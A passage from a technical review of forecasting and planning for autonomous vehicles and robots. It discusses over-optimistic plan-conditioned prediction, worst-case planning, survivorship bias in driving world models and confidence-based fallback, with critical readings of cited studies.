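Fixed forecasts led to far more collisions. Chen and colleagues suspect that several forecasts close to the car sometimes left the optimizer without a feasible path, and that it overreacted to bad forecasts. People do make some room for one another, so a planner that lets forecasts change slightly can be more accurate than one that keeps them fixed. IJP's score of 0.95 corresponds to about two or three collisions. Chen and colleagues attribute these to other vehicles that failed to yield when turning right or changing lanes, and argue that the benchmark wrongly blamed IJP. They may be right about the blame, but one would also expect a planner that plans for other cars to yield to fail when they don't.

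They acknowledge that nothing in the training makes the adjusted trajectories match how people would respond.

Newer planners often generate everyone's motion with a single network. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), for example, uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into trajectories step by step, to produce the robot's plan and its neighbors' futures together. A network that imitates its training data should show people yielding or refusing to yield about as often as they did in that data, so generating motion jointly does not by itself make a planner over-optimistic. The planner becomes over-optimistic if it then selects joint futures by their outcomes, or alters them to improve those outcomes.

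The planner that Wu and Yu (2026), in *JPPD*, built for delivery robots and other slow vehicles does both. While the diffusion model generates a joint future Y, the planner pushes it towards a lower safety cost U(Y), which is high when the robot comes too close to somebody. In an idealized version of the method, the probability of each joint future becomes proportional to

p(Y) × exp(−λ U(Y)),

where λ is the strength of the push. Part of U depends on the distance between the robot and each person, so its gradient moves the two apart by equal amounts. Half of each such correction changes where the person will walk. For a given merge, suppose 20% of the model's futures show a refusal, and the push cuts the weight of those futures by a factor of 20. The share of refusals falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.80), or about 1.2%. Careful logged drivers bias a forecast in the same direction.

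JPPD's robot collided in 0.9% of 1,000 simulated episodes, compared with 2.4% for an earlier planner that forecast before planning. In another set of simulations, removing the safety push raised collisions from 0.4% to 2.6%. The push also moves the robot's own path out of danger, and this benefit evidently outweighed any false optimism. The planner also penalizes plans that pass close to people whose forecasts vary widely, and it recalculates constantly. Applying the push only to the robot's trajectory would be a simple way to separate the two effects. In 200 trials on a real robot, Wu and Yu recorded three collisions, all in the 100 trials with moving obstacles.

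### Does conditioning on the plan make the robot a leader?

In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues extend the criticism to plan-conditioned prediction in general. They argue that it imposes a leader-follower structure, in which everyone else reacts to the robot. The planner may then become too aggressive, because it implicitly assumes that others will adapt to avoid a collision.

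*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) defines these roles. A follower doesn't know what the other driver will do, so it picks the action with the best worst case. A leader assumes the other driver is a follower, predicts that driver's action and chooses its own best action given that prediction. In the merging example, a follower yields because going has a worst-case penalty of 100. A leader expects this and goes. But both drivers may lead, in which case both go and may crash.

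When two agents each wait for the other to go first, neither moves. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) reports this in simulation with two wheelchair-like vehicles that travel side by side so that their passengers can talk. Under one rule, each vehicle predicted that its partner would take a contested gap, so it held back. With this rule, stalls rose from zero to 0.42 per run in one direction around the course.

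The leader's forecast can be correct. If a car has already committed to a merge, an attentive driver behind it usually does best to brake. The forecast fails when the driver hasn't noticed the car or expects it to back off.

Plan-conditioned prediction can assign any probability to people refusing to accommodate the robot's plan, but within each forecast, the robot carries out that plan to the end regardless of what they do. Only the other people can then prevent a collision, so a network that has seen almost no collisions in training will tend to predict that they do. Planning a policy, such as "edge forward, then brake if the driver holds speed", lets the robot help avoid a collision within the forecast. The charge of over-optimism therefore applies most strongly to planners that evaluate long, fixed trajectories and consider only one response to each.

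### Several responses to every plan

Mustafa and colleagues' answer was to sample many responses. Their planner generates random variations on its previous plan and uses SMART to draw several futures for each. It weights each future by its likelihood under SMART. For each driver a and moment k, it then estimates the probability of a collision as

Pₐ = Σ_b w_b × G_b,

where w_b is the weight of future b. To allow for error, the planner surrounds the driver's forecast position with a bell-shaped blur, and G_b is the share of that blur that would overlap the robot's car. The probability of hitting at least one driver is

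P = 1 − ∏ₐ (1 − Pₐ),

which treats the drivers as independent. The plan's penalty rises with P, and jumps if P exceeds a set limit. For example, if one driver causes a collision in a fifth of the weighted futures, P is 20%. With two such drivers it is 36%.

The baselines used the same network and sampled plans the same way, so the comparison isolates how each planner handles responses. Mustafa and colleagues ran all five in nuPlan, with simulated drivers that ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

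| Planner | Lane merges completed | On-ramp collisions | Left-turn collisions | Left-turn deadlocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several responses to each plan | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Most probable response only | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Several responses, probabilities fixed over time | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| Conditioned on the previous plan only | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Predict-then-plan | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |

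The new planner's safety didn't come from waiting. On the ramp it merged in 8.3 seconds on average, compared with 7.5 to 9.1 for the three conditioned baselines and 11.5 for predict-then-plan. Predict-then-plan collided twice despite taking the longest, so ignoring people's responses wasn't safe either.

The samples are small. Mustafa and colleagues report 20 runs per scenario, but 20 runs cannot produce rates of 37.5% or 56.25%. The lane-merge percentages fit 16 runs, in which case the new planner completed 12 merges and the best baseline 10. On the ramp, the three conditioned baselines had 12 collisions in 60 runs, and the new planner had none in 20. If all four conditioned planners had the same true collision rate, the new planner would have none of the 12 collisions about 2% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of a real difference. Predict-then-plan had two collisions, and its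 difference from the new planner could easily be chance, as could the differences in left-turn collisions.

A reasonable forecast can still mislead a planner that uses only the most probable response, as the baseline did. If the driver behind yields with probability 80%, the planner evaluates the merge as though yielding were certain. It will merge whenever the chance of refusal is below 50%, although waiting is better once that chance exceeds 4%. The problem is worse in dense traffic. If four drivers each yield independently with probability 80%, the most probable response of each is to yield, but the chance that all four do is only 41%.

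Sampling brings the refusals back, provided there are enough samples. If a driver refuses 10% of the time, five independent draws will miss the refusal in 59% of calculations, and 20 draws in 12%. Three features of the new planner could also hide refusals:

- SMART draws each move from only the most probable options, which may leave out a rare refusal entirely.
- The planner draws futures according to their probability and then weights them by their likelihood, so it counts the probability twice. If yielding and refusing are each a single trajectory, a 10% chance of refusal becomes 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²), or about 1.2%. The merge then appears to have a penalty of 2.2, when its true average is 10.9.
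- To save time, the planner groups similar plans and runs SMART on one representative of each group. Like INTERACT, it therefore assumes that small changes to a plan hardly affect how people respond.

None of these caused a collision in the 40 on-ramp and left-turn runs, but that is too few to detect a small increase in risk.

Mustafa and colleagues call their planner "active" because it favors plans that make other drivers' intentions clear. When a plan edges into the lane, SMART's forecasts tend to point clearly to either yielding or continuing, whereas a passive plan leaves both possible. If they point to yielding, the estimated risk falls and the planner prefers that plan. This works well if the network correctly predicts how drivers react, but if it overestimates the chance that an assertive move will make people yield, the planner favors assertive moves for the same reason. Replanning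 offers some protection, and the robot did hold back in the uncooperative on-ramp case.

### What worst-case planning costs

A planner that prepares for the worst response does not need to know how probable that response is. This is the right approach in a game such as chess, because the opponent is trying to make the player lose. Villaflor and colleagues cite an experiment with MuZero, a program that learns to play board games, in which treating the opponent as an unknown part of the environment badly weakened its chess. Most drivers and pedestrians, however, are not trying to cause a collision.

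In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, Zhao and Soatto (2025) measured how much worse a planner performs when it treats people's responses as its own to choose. They gave PDM-Closed, the lane-following planner, ten sampled forecasts for each plan and compared ways of combining them. In one test, scored out of 100, a pedestrian steps into the road and either runs or walks slowly.

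| How the planner scores a plan | Fast pedestrian | Slow pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost | 59.2 | 100.0 |
| Average of the worst half | 68.3 | 100.0 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 |
| Average over normal and adversarial forecasts | 74.2 | 100.0 |

The worst-case planner was easily the best with the runner and the worst with the walker. A car that keeps going or speeds up slightly passes the walker before they reach its lane, but one that slows down arrives as they step in front of it, possibly too late to stop. Excessive caution can therefore reduce safety as well as progress.

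The last row is Zhao and Soatto's own method. For each plan, they draw two normal forecasts and guide a diffusion model to produce eight adversarial ones, in which somebody nearly collides with the robot. JPPD's safety push does the opposite, moving people out of the robot's way. Averaging over all ten forecasts gave the best overall score across their three types of scenario, 86.6 compared with 79.5 for the ordinary average and 79.4 for the worst case. Using only adversarial forecasts lowered the score in the single-pedestrian test from 87.1 to 62.1.

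Zhao and Soatto's scenarios involve jaywalkers and drivers who run red lights, where the right action rarely depends on someone making room. Merging often does, so giving adversarial forecasts a lot of weight is more likely to cause a mistake there. If every adversarial forecast showed the other driver refusing to make room, and the normal forecasts gave a 2% chance of a refusal, the car would merge only if the adversarial forecasts had less than about 2% of the total weight, whereas Zhao and Soatto gave them 80%.

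In Morales and Ferreri's simulations, vehicles that assumed the worst of their partner made less progress than vehicles that maximized the pair's combined benefit. The difference was 0.054, with a standard error of 0.034, on a scale where typical progress was around 0.87. Assuming the best of the partner made no measurable difference. But both vehicles ran the same rule and had the goal of staying together, so the partner was cooperative, which a human driver in the next lane may not be.

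Worst-case planning doesn't always reduce performance so much. *LEADER* (2022) trains a network to focus a planner on the most dangerous things that people nearby might do, and reports fewer collisions in crowded traffic without a loss of efficiency. In Villaflor's car-following test, the max-min planner scored almost exactly as high as the best controller in the data. The follower only had to keep enough distance to brake. Once the lead car sped away, it could no longer plausibly brake hard, so the follower could speed up too.

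When a robot merges into dense traffic, by contrast, the driver behind may not reveal whether they will yield until the robot starts to move over, and can still close the gap after that. As long as the robot waits, the driver could plausibly refuse, so a strict worst-case planner stays at the end of the ramp, as a predict-then-plan robot does.

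## Training data in which dangerous encounters end safely

A predictor can overestimate how often people will yield even if it respects the order of events and has every signal the logged driver had. It has to learn people's responses from recordings, which contain few aggressive plans. When a recording does contain one, somebody nearly always prevented the crash.

### Outcomes that no recording contains

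The interventional forecast is a product of one-step factors p(hₜ | pastₜ), and a network can learn each factor only from recordings with a similar past. The support of the data is the range of situations and plans for which they contain examples. The network has to extrapolate outside that range.

In 35 of the junction recordings, the side-road driver pulls out in front of a human who has kept going. Suppose the human then brakes in 21 of them. In the other 14, the side-road driver notices that the human isn't braking and stops halfway out, so all 35 end without a crash. Now suppose a robot plans to pull out and cross whatever the human does. The recordings support a forecast that the human has a 60% chance of braking, but none of them shows what happens when the human doesn't brake and the other car keeps going. If that always ends in a collision, the plan's expected penalty in this situation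 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100 = 40.6.

Giving more weight to scarce cases, a common correction for unrepresentative data, doesn't work here. Only the 21 recordings in which the driver carried on match the robot's plan, and each has a penalty of 1, so their weighted average is 1 whatever the weights. In the earlier formula, p(h | r) = p(h | do(r)) × w(h) / w̄, the crash has w(h) = 0 because no logged driver would have carried on. Its probability in the recordings is therefore zero, and multiplying it by a weight doesn't change that.

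Recording more of the same drivers wouldn't help either, since they would stop halfway every time. More data does help when an outcome is merely rare. If humans fail to brake 4% of the time, which is about the rate at which waiting becomes the better choice, 35 recordings have a 24% chance of containing no failures. With 350 recordings, that chance is negligible.

A network's forecast for a situation missing from its training data depends on the rest of that data. In ordinary driving, cars that approach each other almost never collide, so the network will probably forecast that something prevents the crash.

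### Half a second before a real crash

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured this effect in world models that generate driving video. "Survivorship bias" here means that the data include only the dangerous situations that ended safely. Crashes are rare, nobody can stage them in large numbers on public roads, and the drivers who collect the data resolve most conflicts before they escalate.

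The researchers chose 100 scenes from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. In each scene, the car carrying the camera crashed. They gave two existing world models, Vista and GEM, an image from shortly before the crash and the path the car actually took. The models had to generate everyone else's motion. Reviewers who couldn't see the models' names then judged whether each video showed a collision.

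The researchers ran the same test on their own "neutral" world model. They had trained it on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and MM-AU footage, so crashes made up 41% of the training samples. A dangerous change of course may affect only a small part of the picture, so they also gave errors more weight in the parts that contained other road users.

| Share of generated videos that show a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral model |
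| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 accident scenes, 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| 50 safe clips from the same dashcam collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 safe clips from nuScenes | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

Vista and GEM did even worse when the video started 1 to 2 seconds before impact. Uncertainty about the distant future can't explain their results at half a second before impact, when there is little time left for anyone to avoid the crash. On the safe dashcam clips, the rates of 8% and 2% represent four false collisions and one, a difference that could easily be chance.

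But the 86% may overstate how well the neutral model performs. The timings in the paper imply about six frames a second, and the model receives the car's path as four positions, between 0.8 and 3.3 seconds after the start. In the half-second test, all four positions come after the impact. A path that stops abruptly is a clue that the car hit something, and a network trained on thousands of crashes could learn to use that clue, which would again be future leakage. Smoothing the paths, as the researchers did, weakens the clue but may not remove it. A planner's candidate plan contains no such clue, so tests with real candidate plans are better evidence.

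The safe clips from MM-AU also leave out near misses. They come from the beginning of accident videos, before anything has gone wrong, so they test only routine driving. Suppose one in 20 conflicts of some kind ends in a crash. An accident collection contains that one and leaves out the other 19, so a network trained on it could learn that such conflicts always end in a crash. That network would still pass both tests in the table, but a robot that used it would brake or wait far too often. Ruling this out would require testing the network on near misses that ended safely.

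### Four ways to avoid a collision that happened

For the half-second test, the researchers sorted the videos without a collision into four groups:

- The camera car leaves the path it was given, for example by slowing or stopping before the conflict.
- The two vehicles move at the same speed so that the gap never closes, or the scene freezes or degrades.
- The other road user changes speed or direction.
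- The other road user fades out of the picture.

In videos from both Vista and GEM, the camera car most often avoided the crash by leaving its path. Together with matched speeds and frozen scenes, this accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes. The other road user swerved, changed speed or vanished in only about a quarter. Other people giving way therefore explains only part of the optimism, although it also explains some of the matched-speed cases. For example, in one rear-end crash, Vista's video showed the car ahead keeping pace with the camera car, and GEM's showed it accelerating away.

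The camera car probably avoids the crash so often because, in ordinary recordings, the logged driver is often the one who avoids it. The post-impact positions may also contribute, because a car that stops on impact follows nearly the same path as one that brakes to a stop just before it.

If the robot's car leaves its planned path in a generated video, the video is a forecast for a different plan. Predictors that output positions instead of video avoid this problem if the planner fixes the robot's motion, as INTERACT does by overwriting the robot's tokens. A planner that uses video could estimate the car's motion from each generated clip and discard clips that don't match the plan.

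### Choosing between two plans

The researchers then used the world models to choose between plans. They took 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, for which two driving networks had each proposed a trajectory. In every scene, one trajectory scored above 0.9 on the benchmark and the other below 0.2. A world model generated a video for each, and a program rated the videos by

R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12.

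Each term lies between 0 and 1. S is 1 unless another road user comes within half a metre of the car. If that happens, S is at most 0.5, and it is lower the sooner it happens. T falls if anyone comes within a metre early on, and C measures comfort. P normally rewards progress, but it rewards slowing down instead if the model's own forecast video of the car continuing as before shows a conflict.

The trajectories chosen with Vista scored 0.637 on average, and those chosen with the neutral model scored 0.783. Always choosing the better trajectory would have scored 0.959. These averages imply that choosing with Vista gave the better trajectory in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and choosing with the neutral model did so in 77% to 82%, compared with 50% by chance. NAVSIM replays the recorded traffic whatever the car does, so this is evidence that the neutral model recognizes a collision course,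 not that it predicts how people respond.

The same is true of six trials with a research van in Fitchburg, Wisconsin. Somebody pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the van's path, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle, while a safety operator drove at low speed. From each trial, the researchers picked five images from before the dummy began to cross and five from after. For each image, the world models helped choose between continuing and braking, and the operator's action counted as correct.

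Before the dummy began crossing, the choice was correct for 100% of the images with Vista and 90% with the neutral model. During the crossing, it was correct for 30% with Vista and 100% with the neutral model. In one example from a crossing, continuing was rated 0.75 and braking 0.59 based on Vista's videos, compared with 0.06 and 0.98 based on the neutral model's. Always braking would also have been correct for every image during the crossing, so the neutral model's 90% beforehand matters too. All three of its mistakes were to brake in the last image before the dummy moved. Each stage had 30 images, but images from the same trial resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 30 independent images would.

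The neutral model takes 23 seconds to generate one video, which is much too slow for a moving car, and it uses only a front camera.

### Adding risky driving from a simulator

In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) added missing plans to the training data, rather than the missing outcomes that accident videos supply. They trained a world model on about 4 million clips of real driving and 88,000 from the simulator CARLA. In about half of the simulated clips, a competent program drives for one second, then another drives badly for four seconds by turning off course, forcing a lane change, or switching off the brakes and accelerating into the car ahead.

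Their test of plan selection resembles the Wisconsin test. It used 300 NAVSIM scenes in which exactly one of two driving networks, Transfuser and LTF, succeeded.

| How the trajectory was chosen | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Always Transfuser | 47.7 |
| Always LTF | 47.2 |
| Rated with Vista | 59.2 |
| Average of the two trajectories | 66.8 |
| Rated with ReSim, trained without simulated clips | 69.7 |
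| Rated with ReSim | 74.1 |
| Always the better one | 94.2 |

The simulated clips added 4.4 points, or about 14 more correct choices in 300 scenes. Most of ReSim's lead over Vista has other causes, such as a different base model and a different way of rating the videos. Overall, ReSim led to the better trajectory in about 78% of scenes, close to the figure for the neutral model. The scenes and rating methods differ too much to compare the two figures more precisely.

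The simulated clips also made the generated car follow its given path more closely. On recordings from Waymo, Yang and colleagues estimated the car's motion from each generated video and measured its distance from the trajectory given to the model. The average was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without simulated clips and 0.86 with them. Real videos scored 0.58 rather than zero because the motion estimate is imperfect. These trajectories were ones that drivers had really followed. For risky trajectories, the researchers relied on 15 volunteers, who preferred ReSim's videos both for realism and for how closely they followed the plan.

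In the junction example, a simulator can provide a recording that no careful driver would produce, in which the side-road car carries on and the human doesn't brake. A network can learn from it that the cars collide, because they would also collide on a real road. But a programmer decides how often the simulated human brakes, so the clips contain no evidence about how often real people give way. Yang and colleagues also warn that ReSim may generate false events in complex scenes with several road users.

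### Recognizing an unfamiliar plan

If no dataset can cover every plan, a planner could at least use a detector for unfamiliar plans, as Tang and colleagues recommend. They also want benchmarks to test such detectors, and they cite two earlier studies of how one might work.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several networks on resampled versions of the same expert driving. Each network k estimates the probability qₖ(r | x) that an expert would drive plan r in scene x. The warning signal is their disagreement,

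u(r) = Varₖ [ log qₖ(r | x) ].

The value of u is small when there are plenty of similar examples, because the networks learn much the same thing from them, and large when there aren't, because each network extrapolates in its own way.

Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one simulated town without roundabouts and then tested them on roundabouts. The planner completed 42% of the runs when it judged each plan by the network that rated it lowest, 20% when it used a single network, and 6% when it judged each plan by the network that rated it highest. Disagreement among the networks four seconds before a crash was a useful warning, but a single network's probability for the plan was not. This weakens the case for the check that Tolstaya and colleagues suggested, which uses the model's own probability for a trajectory. Even with the most cautious method, the car failed in more than half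 of the roundabout runs, and Filos and colleagues suggest handing control to a human driver when disagreement is high.

The networks in that study evaluate the robot's own driving, whereas Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, tested detectors on a network that forecasts other cars. When they trained the network on cars leaving a roundabout by one exit and tested it on every exit, its average error rose from 0.53 to 2.96 metres. Whenever a detector signaled a problem, the system switched to a simpler predictor.

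| Detector | Correct verdicts, all exits | Average error after switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement among five networks | 83% | 1.27 m |
| Network that recognizes unfamiliar past motion | 85% | 0.91 m |
| Classifier trained on the predictor's past mistakes | 85% | 0.68 m |
| Comparing the forecast with the driver's next 5 steps | 89% | 0.82 m |
| Comparing the forecast with the driver's next 30 steps | 100% | 0.62 m |

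The five networks often made the same wrong forecast. They had the same design and training data, so they may have learned similar solutions. Watching the real driver for 30 steps always showed whether the forecast was right, but the forecast is 30 steps long, so this check finishes only when the forecast ends.

The classifier did surprisingly well because bad forecasts often look wrong, for example when a car leaves the road or ignores a stop sign. Sun and colleagues note that it could miss a plausible mistake. A forecast that a driver will brake and let the robot in looks plausible, so such a classifier would probably miss the error that matters most for merging. Their predictor didn't take the robot's plan as an input, so the experiment doesn't directly test detectors on unfamiliar plans.

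Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar plans would miss some cases of survivorship bias, because the data can contain many examples of a plan but none of its worst outcome. Suppose the data include thousands of hours of drivers following too closely, but the car ahead never brakes hard. Following closely is then a familiar plan, and every network predicts a safe journey. An imperfect detector will also wrongly pass some unfamiliar plans, and a planner that searches many plans will tend to find them.

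### Robots that share a workspace with people

Robots that work beside people have far less data to learn from than self-driving cars do. *InteRACT* (Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023), which is unrelated to the driving planner INTERACT, started instead by recording pairs of people working together, in 270 episodes averaging 30 seconds each. The pairs set a table, handed over objects, or cooked, with one person stirring a pot while the other added vegetables. A network learned to forecast one person's upper-body motion over the next second from both people's recent motion and where the other person would be at the end of that second.

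They then adapted the network to a robot arm with 217 shorter episodes. A hidden operator would not have been enough for this, because the network also needs to relate a robot's pose to a human one. So they had a person steer the arm with their own hand movements and recorded both. For each robot pose s_R and the operator's matching pose s_H, training added the penalty

1 − cos( f_R(s_R), f_H(s_H) ),

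where f_R and f_H are the network's encodings of the two poses. The penalty is zero when the encodings point in the same direction, so the network can apply to the arm what it learned about people.

Knowing the partner's next position reduced the forecast error in all three human tasks and all three robot tasks, and the pose-matching penalty reduced it further. A network trained only on the robot episodes did much worse. But the robot episodes all follow a cooperative pattern. In one task, the person waits if the robot reaches for the nearer object. In another, whoever moves second waits for whoever moved first. The episodes include no examples of someone who reaches anyway, so a network trained on them will tend to forecast that people wait when the robot reaches.

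Before it forecasts any of the person's motion, the network also receives the robot's position one second in the future. This allows future leakage because the operator could see the person and react, so the arm's later position may reveal what the person had already done. The researchers measured only forecast accuracy and left tests with a planner for later. They recommend separate safety mechanisms, since a wrong forecast at such close range could cause a collision.

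### Inferring dangers from people's precautions

Recordings can contain evidence of a danger even if they don't contain the danger itself. For example, they show that drivers usually move over when passing a cyclist, in case the cyclist swerves. Cyclists rarely swerve, so a network trained on their motion forecasts a straight line, and a planner that relies on the forecast passes too close.

Kedia, Dan and Choudhury (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning*, use such precautions by training a forecaster against a planner. Let r be the path that the recorded person took, r̂ the planner's path and ĥ the forecast. The two networks play for

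max over forecasters, min over planners, of E[ C(r̂, ĥ) − C(r, ĥ) ],

and the forecasts have to stay close to how people really moved. The forecaster gains by forecasting motion that would harm the planner more than the recorded person. If a swerve would cost the planner 100 and the driver who moved over nothing, forecasting it gains 100. If an oncoming car would hit both, the gain is 100 − 100 = 0. The forecaster therefore learns the dangers that people guard against and has no reason to forecast every conceivable one, as a strict worst-case planner would assume.

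In practice, the two networks take turns. The forecaster minimizes

C(r, ĥ) − C(r̂, ĥ) − λ log p(h),

where p(h) is the probability it gives to the recorded motion h and λ sets how realistic it has to be. The planner then adjusts its path to the new forecasts, and the cycle repeats.

Kedia and colleagues tested this on recordings of real pedestrians and in a crowd simulator, using 5,000 episodes from a trained program that steered among five simulated people. In both tests, the new planner's paths had a lower collision penalty against people's actual motion than those of a planner trained with ordinary forecasts. The forecasts became only slightly less accurate, with average error rising from 0.268 to 0.274 in the simulator and from 0.387 to 0.405 on the pedestrian recordings. The results on real pedestrians varied more. The researchers have yet to test the method with people who suddenly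 change their goals while the planner is in control.

The simulated people ignored the robot, and the forecasts don't take its plan as an input, so the method can't yet forecast whether people will yield to it. With plan-conditioned forecasts, the method might suit merging well. Human drivers often merge where someone has to brake for them. A forecast in which the other driver refuses to brake would count equally against the recorded driver and a planner that makes the same merge, so training wouldn't reward the forecaster for it, and the robot wouldn't freeze at the end of the ramp. For the same reason, the method would give no warning if the recorded driver merged only after a nod that the robot's sensors missed.

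## When to fall back on simpler forecasts

A merge takes several seconds, so the robot can check during the merge whether the driver behind is slowing down as forecast. If the driver holds speed, the planner can rely less on the forecast in its next calculation. This correction needs no new training data, and it can work regardless of why the forecast was too favorable, if the evidence comes in time.

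Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed the idea for a small quadcopter crossing a room where someone is walking. Their model assumes that the person is heading for a known goal. From position x, it gives each possible step u the probability

P(u | x; β) = exp( β Q(x, u) ) / Σ exp( β Q(x, u′) ),

where the sum runs over all possible steps u′, and Q is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with the given step. If β is 0, every step is equally probable. As β grows, the model expects an ever more direct walk. Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues treated it as the robot's confidence in its model. The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β and updates these after every observed step:

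new b(β) ∝ P(u | x; β) × b(β).

Suppose a person is 5 metres from their goal and takes a one-metre step sideways. That step is about 59,000 times less probable than a step towards the goal if β is 10, but 95% as probable if β is 0.05. This one step therefore moves almost all the belief to low values of β, and the forecast spreads out over the floor. The planner rejects any position with a forecast collision probability above 1%, so the robot gives the person more room.

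Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot's model didn't include, the adaptive robot stayed farther from them and arrived sooner than robots with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people headed for a goal that the model didn't include, the adaptive robot kept about the same distance as the others but arrived several seconds sooner.

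The model assumes that people do not react to the robot, so it never forecasts that they will yield. Its fallback of widening the forecasts would also freeze the robot in dense traffic. A merging car needs a way to lower its confidence specifically in the prediction that the driver behind will respond to it. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) takes a step in this direction. Its robot infers how closely a person is following a game-theoretic model of the interaction, and uses this to decide which human actions its safety check must cover.

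### BIBeR: adjusting an unconditioned forecast

*Driving is a Game* applies the idea to merging with a planner called BIBeR, short for Bayesian Iterative Best Response. It starts from LAformer, a network that forecasts five possible trajectories for each nearby road user and never receives the robot's plan. A rule-based planner called SPDM supplies 128 candidate plans for the robot. BIBeR leaves all these trajectories as they are and changes only their weights. In each of ten rounds, it updates the robot first and then the other road users, using

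w ← w × exp( c × R ), and then P = w × P⁰, rescaled to add up to 1.

Here w is a trajectory's weight, P⁰ its original probability, R its reward given everyone else's current weights, and c the confidence in the interactive forecast. The robot's reward includes progress, comfort, and a penalty of 1.5 for colliding with someone or coming too close. The reward for other road users includes only the penalty, so other drivers lose nothing by braking in this game.

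Suppose LAformer predicts an 80% chance that the driver behind the robot holds speed and a 20% chance that they brake. The robot has one plan, a merge with a fixed weight of 1, which conflicts with the driver only if they hold speed. With c at 0.5, each round multiplies the weight of holding speed by exp(−0.75) = 0.47. Over ten rounds, the forecast chance of braking rises from 20% to 99.8%.

BIBeR then compares both forecasts with what the driver does. Let N_B be the probability density of the driver's observed state under a bell curve centred on BIBeR's most probable trajectory, and N_L the same for LAformer's. Bayes' rule gives

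new c = c × N_B / ( c × N_B + (1 − c) × N_L ).

Suppose BIBeR forecast that the driver would brake at 2 m/s², but the driver has held speed for one second. BIBeR's forecast position is wrong by 1 metre, and LAformer's is exact. If the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, N_B / N_L = exp(−2) = 0.135, and c falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If LAformer still gives a 20% chance of braking, ten rounds with the new c raise it to only 60%. With the penalties from the earlier merging example, a planner would merge if the chance of braking were 99.8%, but wait if it were 60%. The fallback is only partial, because 60% is still three times LAformer's figure.

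LAformer can't leak the robot's future, but the game can still make BIBeR's plans too optimistic. When BIBeR's developers updated the robot last, so that it adapted to the others, performance dropped significantly. When they used a network that forecasts everyone's motion jointly, the interPlan score fell from 55.59 to 49.37. They explain that a joint forecast commits to one outcome, even if another "best serves the ego's objective", whereas separate forecasts let BIBeR select the outcome that suits the robot. In effect, this lets the planner choose people's responses.

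The confidence estimate is the main safeguard against over-optimistic planning. Turning it on improved time-to-collision compliance, especially in lane changes among learned traffic, but had no consistent effect on the other parts of the score.

### Evidence that arrives too late

BIBeR recalculates ten times a second, but a driver's response is hard to detect in a tenth of a second. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² is then only 1 centimetre behind where it would have been at constant speed, compared with 25 centimetres after half a second and 1 metre after a full second. Drivers also need about half a second to react, so clear evidence of whether a driver is yielding may come 1.5 seconds after the robot starts to move over. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, the robot's car would by then be well over the lane marking. Watching for longer before the merge doesn't solve the problem, because a driver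 who holds speed when nobody is merging may still yield to a car that merges.

*Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) scores forecasts by how much time remains before one outcome of an interaction becomes inevitable. The same measure would suit confidence estimates, since a drop in confidence is useful only if it comes while the robot can still back out.

One way to get evidence sooner is to make a small, reversible move and watch the response. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, built a planner that estimates a single trait of the other driver, from cooperative to aggressive, along with the variance of that estimate. It favors moves that should reduce the variance, and it requires a safety margin of

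h + κ × variance,

where h is the basic margin and κ sets how much uncertainty adds to it. They compared it with three reduced versions in 2,880 simulated merges and junction crossings.

| Version | Collisions | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treats its best estimate of the driver as certain | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed safety margin | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probes, but margin ignores uncertainty | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
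| Probes, and margin grows with uncertainty | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

Probing was safest when the margin also grew with uncertainty. The fixed margin led to even fewer collisions but took 40% longer. The robot faced a single driver in every run, and the method assumes that the driver's trait doesn't change during the encounter.

A probe can also change what it is supposed to measure. In an example from *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), the other driver takes the robot's small probes as a commitment to cross first, and yields. The robot then rates the driver as cooperative, although the driver may have yielded only because of the pressure.

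In *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change*, Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg (2026) present a controller that plans for the worst of nine models of the driver in the target lane, which differ in how soon and how hard the driver brakes. It switches to a single model only after it detects the driver braking. In their simulation, an obstacle appears 6 metres ahead of the robot's car while another car approaches in the next lane. With a controller that assumed the other car would hold its speed, the robot's car found no feasible maneuver and hit the obstacle, whereas with the new controller it changed lanes safely. But in all nine models the driver eventually brakes for a car that moves in front, so the controller does not plan for a driver who refuses to yield.

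### How mixed forecasts scored

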